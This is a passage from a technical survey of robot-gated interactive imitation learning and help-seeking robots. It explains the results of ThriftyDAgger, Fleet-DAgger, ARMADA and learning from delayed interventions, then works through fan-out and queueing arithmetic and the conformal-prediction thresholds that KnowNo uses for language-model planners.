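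Two versions of ThriftyDAgger each used only one of the signals. Without help, both policies succeeded in 49 of 100 trials, so about ten of 20 attempts would be expected to fail. With novelty alone, two of 20 failed and the robot called for help 30 times. With risk alone, eight failed and it called 12 times. In this test, novelty therefore caught most of the failures that the gate prevented. The risk estimate is meant for familiar but difficult moments, such as when the ring is wedged against the side of the cylinder. Its effect can't be measured here because novelty alone left only two failures that the risk estimate might have prevented.

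Risk made a bigger difference to what the robot learned. The policy succeeded alone in 73 trials with both signals and 49 without risk. But removing risk also removes it from the rule for handing back control, so takeovers end sooner, and the supervisor supplied only 936 actions during training. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of calling at risky moments from that of keeping the supervisor in control until the risk has passed. On the block-stacking task, both signals again helped the robot learn, but novelty mattered more. The robot succeeded alone in 52 trials with both signals, 31 without risk and 8 without novelty.

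### When fewer switches are worth longer takeovers

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the supervisor less often than the other robot-gated methods, but each takeover lasted much longer. Dividing human actions by switches in the table gives about 50 actions per takeover, compared with 9 for LazyDAgger and 5 for SafeDAgger. Whether this saves effort depends on L, the number of time steps of delay that a switch causes.

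Applying the burden formula, B = C(L + I), to Hoque and colleagues' averages gives a burden of 0.88L + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger, 3.89L + 19.8 for SafeDAgger and 1.46L + 13.2 for LazyDAgger. The second term in each is C × I, the number of human actions per episode. Hoque and colleagues do not report these burden figures themselves.

| Delay per switch (L) | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
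| 0 | 19.8 | 13.2 | 43.6 |
| 10 | 58.7 | 27.8 | 52.4 |
| 60 | 253.2 | 100.8 | 96.4 |

ThriftyDAgger places less burden on the supervisor during training than SafeDAgger when a switch takes more than about 8 time steps, and less than LazyDAgger only when it takes more than about 52. Participants in the user study described below took roughly two seconds per action, so these break-even points would be about 16 seconds and a little under two minutes. A supervisor who has to walk to the robot could easily need that long. Someone who only has to switch to another window on the same screen would be better off with LazyDAgger, if burden during training were all that mattered.

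The averages cover only successful episodes, which makes both LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger look better than they were, to different degrees. During training, LazyDAgger completed 37 of 67 episodes and ThriftyDAgger 76 of 86. Over all 10,000 steps, ThriftyDAgger made 84 switches and LazyDAgger 82, but ThriftyDAgger's supervisor performed more than four times as many actions. ThriftyDAgger therefore required more human effort for the same amount of training, however long the delay per switch, but it completed twice as many tasks. Per completed task, it required less total effort than LazyDAgger if each switch caused a delay of more than about 25 steps.

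The extra training effort also produced a better policy, which reduced the burden later. In the 20 trials with help, ThriftyDAgger made 27 switches with 426 human actions, and SafeDAgger made 81 with 396. ThriftyDAgger's burden was therefore lower than SafeDAgger's when each switch caused a delay of more than about half a time step. LazyDAgger, with 30 switches and 290 actions, had a lower burden than ThriftyDAgger for delays of up to about 45 steps, but it failed in nearly half of the trials, which the formula doesn't take into account.

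### Three robots and a card game

These counts come from one robot and a supervisor with nothing else to do. In the user study with ten participants, the three simulated robots had to thread rings. Under the robot-gated methods, a chime told the participants when to leave their card-matching game. They then switched screens, steered the robot until it no longer needed help, and went back to the game. If several robots needed help at once, they waited in a queue. Each participant tried all four methods in random order, for 350 time steps each, and Hoque and colleagues recorded these averages:

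| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Average robot idle time, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198.0 | 5.1 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 219.5 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179.4 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

The robots completed 80% more tasks with ThriftyDAgger than with the next best method, and participants found 58% more card pairs than with LazyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger also needed the fewest human actions, although it had needed the most in the ring experiment with one robot. With several robots, it placed the lowest burden on the human of the robot-gated methods for any switching delay. The counts for this experiment include failed attempts, in which a robot can keep asking for help without making progress. Participants felt that the robots repeatedly asked for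 help in very similar states under SafeDAgger.

After trying all the methods, the participants rated their mental load and frustration on a scale from 1 to 5. Both were lower for ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than for SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger. SafeDAgger's frequent interruptions kept participants from making progress in the game, and HG-DAgger was tiring because they had to keep track of three robots at once.

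The recorded times give an idea of how much time that monitoring takes. Under HG-DAgger, participants steered for an average of 533 seconds but had to pay attention for the whole 793-second session. Under ThriftyDAgger, they steered for 365 seconds out of 626 and could spend the rest on the game. The HG-DAgger sessions were longer partly because the computer had to display all three robots.

A study of ten people playing a card game for about ten minutes can show that interruptions hurt concentration, but not how a supervisor would cope with a full working day. A robot in the study could also wait in the queue without getting into trouble, so the average wait mattered much less than it would for a machine that cannot safely stop.

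### A cable on a real robot

Hoque and colleagues also tried ThriftyDAgger on a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs. The policy received only 64-by-64-pixel colour images of the workspace. It started from 25 demonstrations and trained for 1,500 steps. During training, a person took over with the robot's own hand controllers when it called for help.

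The policy trained by cloning never completed the task in 15 trials. Working alone, HG-DAgger's policy succeeded in 10 of 15 and ThriftyDAgger's in 12. With a supervisor available, both succeeded in all 15, with six takeovers each. The supervisor performed 23 actions in total with ThriftyDAgger and 41 with HG-DAgger. The experiment shows that the gate can work with camera images and match a person's choices about when to step in, but two more successes in 15 trials are not evidence that ThriftyDAgger trains better policies than HG-DAgger. Hoque and colleagues did not run SafeDAgger or LazyDAgger on this task, so there is no comparison with another robot-gated method.

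The software also prevented the robot from hitting the pegs. If an action would have brought the robot within one centimetre of a peg's centre, the software moved the action to the edge of that zone. A missed hazard could therefore lead to a tangled or unfinished cable, but not a collision.

### Later comparisons

In 2025, *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* reported a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency in simulated driving and grid worlds. Its method, AIM, learns from a person's decisions about when to step in. A person watches the robot for a number of episodes and takes over when necessary. A network then learns to output −1 for the person's action in each recorded state, and +1 for the robot's action if it differs too much from the person's. The robot calls for help when the output for its next action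 exceeds a threshold.

As the robot learns to act like the person, fewer of its actions get a +1 in training, so the calls become rarer without anyone changing a budget. A second training rule passes high values back to earlier states, which is meant to let the robot call before it makes a mistake. But someone has to monitor the robot during the initial episodes, which offsets some of the attention the method saves.

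The paper illustrates its case against uncertainty with two driving examples. In the first, a car ahead suddenly turned right, and the human driver judged that a takeover was needed, but the variance across the ensemble stayed below its threshold. Later, with a more proficient policy, the variance triggered a call on a bend that the driver thought the car could handle. Both examples used EnsembleDAgger's criterion and show that variance is a weak signal, but ThriftyDAgger also estimates risk, which might have triggered a call when the car ahead turned.

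*Reward-DAgger* later tested ThriftyDAgger on much larger policies than the small networks of 2021 and found that it often called for help while the robot was succeeding.

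## Fleet-DAgger: sharing a few people among many robots

The gates described so far decide when one robot should call for help. If a company has a hundred robots and ten people on call, more than ten robots may call at once, so the software must also choose which robots get help first. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a problem of allocating M supervisors to N robots, where M is much smaller than N. The robots work on separate tasks but share one policy, so correcting one robot can improve them all.

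A supervisor can help only one robot at a time. If the robot is still working, the supervisor steers it. If it has fallen over or can't continue for some other reason, the supervisor performs a hard reset, such as standing it up again. At each time step, the software gives every robot a priority score and assigns the supervisors by these rules:

1. A supervisor who is resetting a robot finishes the reset.
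2. A supervisor who is steering continues for at least a minimum number of steps, which prevents rapid switching.
3. After that, the supervisor stays if the robot still has a high priority.
4. Each free supervisor goes to the robot with the highest score among those without help.
5. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if a supervisor is free.

Hoque and colleagues' own scoring method, C.U.R. (constraint, uncertainty and risk), ranks robots that need a reset first, then those whose ensemble variance exceeds a threshold, then those at high risk. Risk here is the estimated probability that the robot will need a reset, whereas in ThriftyDAgger it was the probability of not completing the task.

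Suppose the threshold is 0.05 for uncertainty and 0.5 for risk, and three supervisors are free. Robot A has fallen, B has an uncertainty of 0.08, and C has an uncertainty of 0.20. Robot D is in a familiar state but has a risk of 0.7. The supervisors go to A, C and B. D continues with its own policy and may well fall, even though the software detected the danger, because all three supervisors are busy with other robots.

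C.U.R. makes an exception at the start of training, when it leaves fallen robots on the ground. On one task it did this for the first 1,000 of 10,000 steps. A robot with a poor policy would soon fall again, so the supervisors' time is better spent steering the other robots, which produces training data.

### Return on human effort

To compare allocation methods, Hoque and colleagues define the return on human effort (ROHE) as the expected value of

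ROHE = (M / N) · R / (1 + H)

where R is the total reward the fleet earns and H is the total time supervisors spend helping. In their experiments, R is the number of completed tasks and H is in hundreds of time steps. The 1 avoids a division by zero if nobody helps.

If 100 robots complete 1,000 tasks and ten supervisors help for 50,000 steps in total, the ROHE is 0.1 × 1,000 / 501, or about 0.2. If twenty supervisors shared the same 50,000 steps, M would double and so would the ROHE, to 0.4. The formula compares the reward per robot with the work per supervisor, so it doesn't measure what the help costs an employer, who also pays people while they wait for calls. A high ROHE can also go with poor performance. In one test, a version of the method that ranked robots only by uncertainty had a very high ROHE early on, when it had completed few tasks but had requested hardly any help.

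### A hundred simulated robots

The main experiments simulated 100 robots and ten supervisors. The supervisors were programs trained by reinforcement learning. In one task, a humanoid had to walk without falling. The others used a four-legged walker and a robot hand that turned a cube. A reset took five time steps, and a takeover lasted at least five. The policies started from 5,000 recorded actions. Each training run lasted 10,000 steps, and the experiments used three random seeds.

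During training, C.U.R. completed more tasks than the alternatives and had a higher ROHE on all three, up to 8.8 times as high. The alternatives included versions of EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger adapted to fleets, and a method that chose at random which robots to help. Hoque and colleagues set the random method to use about as much human time as C.U.R.

They then ran the trained policies for another 10,000 steps, with supervisors performing only resets. The table gives the number of successes for the whole fleet:

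| Help during training | Humanoid | Four-legged walker | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets only, with extra demonstrations | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| Random robots | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Fleet version of EnsembleDAgger | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| Fleet version of ThriftyDAgger | – | – | 4,296 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| The supervisor program in control throughout | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

Random help produced the best policy for the hand and nearly the best for the humanoid. Steering helped the robots learn, but carefully choosing which robots to steer made less difference than the ROHE results suggest. Careful choice did reduce failures in walking. The four-legged robots trained with C.U.R. needed 64 resets in this test, compared with 232 for those trained with random help and 109 for those trained with the EnsembleDAgger version.

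Hoque and colleagues also varied the number of supervisors from 1 to 50. Robots fell faster than a single supervisor could reset them, which left that person little time for anything else. On the walking tasks, 25 supervisors did almost as well as 50, and ten gave the highest ROHE, because larger groups gave help that the robots didn't need. A minimum takeover length of five steps gave a higher ROHE than either a single step or 20 steps or more.

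### Four arms and two people

For a physical test, four robot arms at two sites half a mile apart each pushed a small cube to a target on a board. The policy used an overhead view of the board to choose one of four pushes. Two members of the research team steered the arms over the internet and put the cube back when it reached the edge. Each method had three trials of 250 steps per arm.

C.U.R. again had the highest ROHE, the most successes and the fewest resets, but by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues give two likely reasons for the small margin. The risk estimate is harder to train on images, and people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so a robot can be uncertain when it doesn't need help.

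The method also assumes that supervisors know at once what is happening to any robot and can switch to it without delay, which means L is zero in the burden formula from *ThriftyDAgger*.

### ARMADA: a queue for failing robots

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule on real robots. A robot that detects a failure puts a request in a queue, and the next idle operator takes the oldest request. The order ignores urgency, so a robot about to drop something may wait behind one that is merely stuck.

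The failure detector, FLOAT, compares the whole attempt so far with the demonstrations. The policy's image network turns each camera image into a list of numbers. FLOAT then matches the moments of the attempt to those of each demonstration using optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of points with the smallest total distance. The FLOAT index is the total distance to the closest demonstration. The robot calls for help when the index exceeds a high percentile of the values from earlier successful attempts.

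By then the task may be impossible to complete. If a robot has knocked over a cup of marbles, for instance, even a skilled operator can't pour them into the bowl. ARMADA therefore moves the robot back to where it was when the index was last at most a fifth of its current value, while a person restores the scene. The operator then demonstrates how to do the step correctly from there.

Yu and colleagues report an average detection accuracy of nearly 95% on four tasks, where accuracy is the mean of the shares of failed and successful attempts that the detector classified correctly. A more detailed comparison covers two of the tasks and includes two detectors that look only at the current moment:

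| Detector | Mug: failures detected | Mug: false alarms | Marbles: failures detected | Marbles: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOAT | 78% | 18% | 98% | 9% |
| Distance to the nearest demonstrated moments | 71% | 68% | 87% | 57% |
| Uncertainty of the policy's image features | 36% | 8% | 43% | 4% |

The false-alarm columns give the share of successful attempts in which the detector raised an alarm. FLOAT had the best balance between detections and false alarms, but it missed more than a fifth of the failures when the robot hung a mug on a holder. A warning counted as a detection however late it came. FLOAT reacts only once the attempt has departed from the demonstrations, and Yu and colleagues describe a case where it detected an early failure only after a delay. It also raised a false alarm when a robot took unusually long to grasp the mug but then succeeded.

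ARMADA trained policies on 50 demonstrations per task, then ran three rounds of attempts, retraining after the first two. The human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, an earlier method in which a person watches the robot throughout. ARMADA started from a higher rate because returning the robot to an earlier point requires more help at first, so the larger drop doesn't mean that its operators did less than half as much work as those using Sirius. However, the intervention rate leaves out the time Sirius's operators spent watching, which ARMADA largely removes. ARMADA's success rate rose by 25.9 points on average, more than four times the gain with Sirius.

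Yu and colleagues also ran three towel-folding robots at once, in rounds of 20 minutes. They collected more than twice as much human correction data as with one robot, and the policy did better in a new setting. They count busy operators as an advantage because each correction provides data, but a company that wants to save labour would count those hours as a cost. People still have to restore the scene by hand.

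### How many robots one person can serve

Robotics researchers had been studying the human side of this problem since the early 2000s. They call the number of robots one person can operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from the neglect time, which is how long a robot performs acceptably without attention, and the effort of each interaction. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, write it as

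fan-out = NT / IT + 1

where NT is the neglect time and IT is the interaction time, the time a person needs to get the robot working well again. While one robot works alone, the person can serve NT / IT others. A car without any automation has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is 1.

In a mixed team, each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the person to serve all the others. Suppose nine robots need two minutes of help each, and a tenth can work alone for only ten minutes. One person can't manage this team, because helping the other nine takes 18 minutes.

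Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measured how many robots people could really keep going. Eight participants at a time raced for prize money, each using 18 simulated robots to find ten targets in a maze. Olsen and Wood gave them more robots than they could handle and recorded the average number that were active:

| Type of robot | Fan-out with 35% obstacles | Fan-out with 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
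| Stops at any obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a route around obstacles within sensor range | 5.11 | 9.09 |

The fan-out depended on the robot, its surroundings and the interface. On a smaller screen, where participants had to scroll, the fan-out of the planning robots fell from 5.11 to 3.97 in the denser maze.

### Why robots wait before people are fully busy

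Suppose 20 robots each ask for help three times an hour, and each request takes two minutes. Together they need 20 × 3 × 2 = 120 minutes of help per hour, which would keep two people fully busy. The fan-out formula gives the same result. Each robot works alone for 18 minutes and then needs two minutes of help, so one person can serve 18 / 2 + 1 = 10 robots.

This works without waiting only if the requests come at perfectly regular intervals. If they come at random, three robots may call within the same minute, and the third has to wait. A few minutes later there may be no requests, but the supervisors can't use this free time to answer calls in advance. So queues form even when there are enough people on average.

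A standard queueing model shows how long the waits become. In this version, robots work alone for an average of 18 minutes and then need help for an average of two minutes, with both times following an exponential distribution. A waiting robot stands still and makes no further requests.

| Robots | Supervisors | Share of time supervisors are busy | Average wait per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 49% | 23 seconds |
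| 15 | 2 | 71% | 1 minute 10 seconds |
| 20 | 2 | 88% | 2 minutes 47 seconds |
| 20 | 3 | 65% | 30 seconds |
| 10 | 1 | 83% | 4 minutes 2 seconds |

With 20 robots and two supervisors, the average wait for help is longer than the help itself. The supervisors are still free 12% of the time, because waiting robots make no new requests. A third supervisor cuts the wait to half a minute. In the last row, two supervisors each look after ten particular robots instead of sharing all 20, and the average wait rises to over four minutes because one person can be idle while the other has a queue.

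A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo suggests that operators may be more effective below their maximum load, which is some evidence for leaving spare capacity. The queueing model's assumption that the robots' problems are independent is also optimistic. One event can make many robots call at once, as in the surge of requests to Waymo's remote assistance service.

### The cost of switching and of false alarms

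The two minutes per request must include the time a person needs to understand the situation. Crandall and colleagues call this the switching interval and point out that the robot's performance may keep falling during it. The person therefore has to turn to the robot before its performance reaches the acceptable minimum. If understanding the situation added 30 seconds to each request in the example, the 20 robots would need 150 minutes of help per hour, or two and a half people, and the fan-out would drop from ten to eight.

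Olsen and Wood found indirect evidence that switching between robots adds effort. They divide interaction time into choosing a robot, recalling its situation, solving its problem and giving the command. In one test, they changed only the speed of the robots that bounce off obstacles. At the slowest speed, participants kept an average of 4.44 robots active, and the calculated effort per interaction was 3.51. At the highest speed, they kept 1.62 active, and the effort was 2.53. Each interaction took about 39% more effort when participants managed more robots, which Olsen and Wood attribute to monitoring and switching. However, they calculated the effort from the fan-out and the robots' activity time and did not time the switches. The robots also couldn't crash, so the test could not show whether people make dangerous errors just after switching.

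False alarms add switches that achieve nothing. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, object that the usual fan-out measure leaves them out. At FLOAT's detection rates on ARMADA's mug task, 100 attempts with 50 failures would produce 39 justified calls and about nine false alarms. If a better policy failed only ten times, the same detection rates would produce about eight justified calls and 16 false alarms, so two calls in three would be unnecessary.

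Operators might then check less carefully or answer more slowly, which would make the justified calls less useful. Yu and colleagues did not measure operator fatigue or how people's responses changed over time. The sessions in the ThriftyDAgger user study were too short to show such changes.

### Corrections that come too late

Delays also affect what a robot learns. If a supervisor takes over just before a robot hits a tree, the recording shows how to avoid the tree, but not how to stay on the path. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) tested the effect of such delays on HG-DAgger, in which the supervisor decides when to step in. The experiment used a simulated humanoid with a program as the supervisor, and varied how much error could accumulate before the program took over, with datasets of the same size.

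| Average delay of the corrections | Reward of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 |
| Average | 3,714 |
| High | 3,343 |

The trained policy's runs also ended early about three times as often with high delay as with low delay. Late corrections made the policy worse here, although they could in principle have made it more robust by showing it more severe situations.

Zhu and colleagues saw delays arise naturally when people supervised simulated cars. Some people didn't react in time, and others saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover. In a robot-gated system, slow detection, a queue and the switching interval could also let a mistake develop before a person takes over, if the robot keeps acting in the meantime. A robot that stops when it calls would lose time but not drift any further.

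Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI) accounts for late takeovers by asking the supervisor to rate each delay on a four-point scale. A 1 means the robot had made only a minor mistake, and a 4 means it had already crashed or the takeover came too late to save it. The software then compares stretches of driving. If a supervisor who was tolerating large errors took over after one stretch, and a supervisor who was equally or less tolerant did not take over after another, the first stretch must have been worse. A network learns from many such pairs how bad each action is in each state. The policy learns to copy the corrections and to avoid bad actions, including those made well before the takeover.

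On a simulated motorway with human supervisors, 34% of LfDI's runs ended in a crash or another driving violation, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. This took more than 2,200 takeovers, the most of any experiment. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' ratings with rough estimates of the delay, LfDI's share of such runs rose to 58%. The gain was much smaller at an intersection, where 40% of runs ended this way instead of 45%, and the share of completed tasks was about the same.

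With high-delay data on the humanoid task, LfDI raised the reward to 3,863. This recovered more than half of the reward lost to late corrections, but ordinary HG-DAgger with prompt corrections still did better.

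## KnowNo: language-model planners that ask which option is meant

KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues presented in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), asks clarifying questions, whereas most of the systems described so far hand the controls to the person who answers a call. In KnowNo, a language model plans the robot's next step, and separate software carries it out by grasping and moving objects.

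KnowNo lets the user decide how often the robot may fail, and the number of questions follows from that. ThriftyDAgger instead limits the number of calls directly.

### Turning the next step into a multiple-choice test

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To score a whole step, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", one could multiply the probabilities of its tokens. But long sentences would then score lower just because they contain more tokens. Different wordings of the same step would also compete with each other. KnowNo avoids both problems by having the model answer a multiple-choice question:

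1. An object detector lists the objects in view. The software puts this list and the user's instruction into a prompt, along with worked examples from other scenes.
2. The model writes four candidate steps with different meanings.
3. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles all five.
4. The software asks the model which letter is correct and records the probabilities of the letters A to E.
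5. It removes every option whose probability is below a threshold.
6. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot asks the user to choose from what remains.

If the correct step is missing from the four candidates but the fifth option remains, the user can tell the robot what to do. If none of the remaining options is right, the user stops the robot.

Ren and colleagues compared the letter probabilities with two ways of scoring whole sentences. A simulated arm had to move coloured blocks and bowls, and the instructions were ambiguous in one of three ways. All the methods aimed for a success rate of 85%. The table shows how often the robot asked for help:

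| What was ambiguous | Letter probabilities | Product of token probabilities | Same, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object's name or colour ("the receptacle") | 18% | 32% | 36% |
| The direction ("next to the bowl") | 69% | 82% | 88% |
| The number ("a few blocks") | 79% | 100% | 100% |

Adjusting for length made no real difference, so length cannot fully explain the advantage of using multiple-choice letters. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model's confidence estimates are also more accurate in this format.

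### Deriving the threshold

The letter probabilities are unreliable, since a model may give an option a probability of 0.8 and still be wrong far more often than one time in five. Conformal prediction accounts for this by measuring, on examples with known answers, how low the probability of the right answer tends to be.

These examples are the calibration set. Ren and colleagues collect N situations of the kind the robot will meet, and a person marks the correct option in each. If f is the probability that the model gave to the correct option, the example's score is

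s = 1 − f

A high score means that the model gave the right answer little probability. The software sorts the N scores from smallest to largest.

Now the robot meets a new situation. Nobody has marked the correct option, so its score is unknown. But if the new situation comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to fall into any of N + 1 places: below the smallest score, between any two neighbours, or above the largest. Exactly k of these places lie below the k-th smallest score, so the new score is no higher than that one with a probability of at least k/(N + 1). The user wants this probability to be at least 1 − ε, where ε is the acceptable failure rate, so the software uses

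k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For N = 400 and ε = 0.15, the product is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so k is 341.

Let q be the 341st smallest score. In at least 85% of new situations, the correct option has 1 − f ≤ q, so f ≥ 1 − q. The robot can therefore discard every option with a probability below 1 − q and still keep the correct one at least 85% of the time. The remaining options are called the prediction set, and the 85% is called its coverage.

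In the paper's main example, a user asks the robot to place "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter. The threshold is 0.21, which corresponds to a q of 0.79.

| Candidate step | Probability | Remains? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.44 | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.41 | Yes |
| Put the plastic bowl in the recycling bin | 0.08 | No |
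| Put the metal bowl in the landfill bin | 0.03 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks whether the user means the plastic bowl or the metal one. If the model had given the plastic bowl 0.70 and the metal one 0.15, only the plastic bowl would have remained and the robot would have acted without asking.

The derivation does not assume that the model is accurate. If a model often gives the right answer a low probability, q rises and the threshold 1 − q falls, so more options remain and the robot asks the user more often, but the failure rate stays within its limit. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, no other method with the same coverage would leave fewer options on average.

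### Reusing one calibration set

The 85% is an average over both new situations and all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. In practice, they collect one set and keep using it. If that set happens to contain unusually easy examples, the threshold will be too high and the robot will discard correct options too often.

Coverage varies from one calibration set to another, following a beta distribution with parameters k and N + 1 − k. With the 341st of 400 scores, about one calibration set in a hundred would give coverage below 81%. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate with a smaller ε than the user asked for, chosen so that 99% of calibration sets reach the target. For 400 examples and a target of 85%, they use the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st. This raises the average coverage to 357/401, or 89%, and makes the robot ask more questions.

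The size of the calibration set also limits how low a guaranteed failure rate can be. If ε is smaller than 1/(N + 1), k is larger than N, so there is no kth score and the robot would have to keep every option and ask every time. Guaranteeing a failure rate of one in 10,000 would thus take at least 9,999 examples, even without the adjustment for luck. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step examples, so labeling 9,999 at that rate would take about 37 hours. The threshold would then be the lowest probability the model gave the right answer in any example, so the robot would probably still ask about nearly everything.

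### Plans with several steps

If a robot had an 85% chance of keeping the correct option at each of three steps, and the errors were independent, it would keep the correct option at all three only 61% of the time. But the steps aren't independent, because what the robot faces at the second step depends on what it did at the first.

KnowNo solves this by treating the whole task as one example. A person marks the correct option at every step, and the software uses the lowest of the model's probabilities for these options. If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.35 and 0.80, f is 0.35 and the score is 0.65. The software calculates the threshold from these scores as before, and the robot applies it at every step. If the lowest probability is above the threshold, the others are too, so the correct option remains at every step in at least 1 − ε of tasks.

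The calibration examples assume that the robot did all the earlier steps correctly. If it makes a mistake in use, it may end up in a situation unlike any of them. This doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because a task with a wrong step already counts as a failure. The threshold depends on the lowest probability across a task's steps, which is usually lower when there are more steps. Longer tasks therefore have lower thresholds, and the robot asks more questions at each step.

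Some instructions have several acceptable answers, such as a request for a soda from a user who would be happy with either Coke or Sprite. In these cases, Ren and colleagues treat the acceptable option with the highest probability as the correct one, so the prediction set contains at least one acceptable option at the guaranteed rate. But if the model gives Coke and Sprite 0.45 each, both stay in the set and the robot asks which one the user wants, even though either would do.

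### Results from 2023

Most of the experiments used PaLM 2, a Google language model from that year. The main alternative to KnowNo was Simple Set, which treats the model's probabilities as accurate and adds options, starting with the most probable, until their total reaches the target. If the five probabilities are 0.70, 0.12, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, and the target is 85%, Simple Set includes three options, so the robot asks. KnowNo with a threshold of 0.21 keeps only the first option, so the robot acts.

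In the simulated block task, with 200 trials per method for each kind of ambiguity, KnowNo came closest overall to the target success rate of 85%. In the most ambiguous setting, it needed up to 24 percentage points less help than Simple Set for the same success rate. Asking the model to list the plausible options itself worked badly, succeeding only 35% of the time when the direction was ambiguous. Another method asked the model the same question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and counted the answers. This did well at moderate success rates, but it took 20 times as much computation, and in some scenes none of the 20 answers was right.

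Ren and colleagues then ran two main tests on real robots. In the first, an arm sorted three toy food items onto two plates to suit a simulated user, and the prompt included only some of that user's preferences. In the second, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched things, put them in drawers or threw them away. For some instructions, it had to work out what a pronoun referred to, such as which of two items was rotten. Other instructions could lead to unsafe actions, as with the metal bowl.

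In the table, plan success means the robot chose the right steps, with help if it asked. Task success means it also carried them out. For Simple Set, Ren and colleagues chose a setting that matched KnowNo's plan success in simulation, so they could compare how much help each method needed.

| Task | Method | Plan success | Task success | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
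| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| | KnowNo with GPT-3.5 | 87% | not tested | 86% |

The robot met its planning target in both tasks, but it asked often. In food sorting, it asked at 58% of the steps with KnowNo and 72% with Simple Set, and few trials had no questions. A further test used two arms with limited reach, and every instruction was ambiguous about which arm to use or which object was meant. In that test, the robot asked in 92% of cases and chose the right plan in 84%.

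The kitchen results also give a rough idea of how many questions were necessary. The robot chose a wrong plan in 38 of 100 cases without help and in 13 with KnowNo, so the answers prevented about 25 wrong plans. The robot asked 67 times. For up to 13 of the other 42 questions, the right option may have been missing, so no answer could have led to the right plan. At least 29 questions were therefore asked when the robot's first choice was right. These count as false alarms, but many of the first choices would have been lucky guesses, because Ren and colleagues picked the user's intention at random when an instruction left the choice of drawer open, and the robot had no way to work it out.

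GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, gave poor probabilities, favouring the letters D and E over A and B whatever the options were. KnowNo still met the target with it, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with PaLM 2. A version of PaLM 2 with extra training in following instructions cut the average number of options left from 2.22 to 1.86, but the robot asked just as often. The improvement came mostly from shortening lists of three or four options, and the robot still has to ask when two remain.

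### What KnowNo guarantees

With all its conditions, the guarantee is that the robot completes at least 1 − ε of its tasks on average, provided that

- new situations come from the same distribution as the calibration examples,
- the text prompt describes the scene correctly,
- the robot can carry out the steps the planner chooses, and
- the user answers truthfully.

If the calibration set was unlucky, the rate may still be lower, but with the adjustment this happens at most 1% of the time.

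The first condition fails if, for example, the robot moves to a household where people phrase their requests differently. ConformalDAgger, a later method for robots that learn from human takeovers, adjusts its threshold as circumstances change.

The second condition caused trouble even in the laboratory. In the food-sorting task, the object detector often confused dark items, such as the toy peanut butter and the toy meat patty, so Ren and colleagues avoided putting them in the same scene. If the detector in the kitchen labels a metal bowl as plastic, the language model receives a false description and may choose that bowl with high confidence. A threshold on the model's probabilities can't catch this error, because it occurs before the model is involved.

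The third condition explains the gap between plan success (87%) and task success (76%) in the kitchen. The robot's movements succeeded about 86% of the time, and 86% of 87% is about 75%. In food sorting the movements almost never failed, but Ren and colleagues had put clear tape on some of the toys, such as the doughnut and the waffle, to give the suction gripper a smoother surface.

The fourth condition was true by design in these experiments, but the operators who answer requests from Waymo's cars can make mistakes.

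Even when all four conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the average failure rate across all requests. Suppose a robot gets 1,000 requests, 950 for drinks and 50 involving the microwave. If it fails on 100 of the drink requests and all 50 of the microwave requests, its overall failure rate is 15%, which a guarantee with ε = 0.15 allows. One could calibrate separately for microwave requests, with a smaller ε, but that would require enough examples of them.

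In KnowNo, a missed hazard occurs when only one option remains, it is wrong, and the robot acts on it without asking. If several options remain and all are wrong, the task also fails, but the user sees the list and can stop the robot. The limit ε covers both kinds of failure, so in the worst case every permitted failure is a missed hazard. Every failure also counts equally toward the limit, whether the robot brings the wrong drink or starts a fire.

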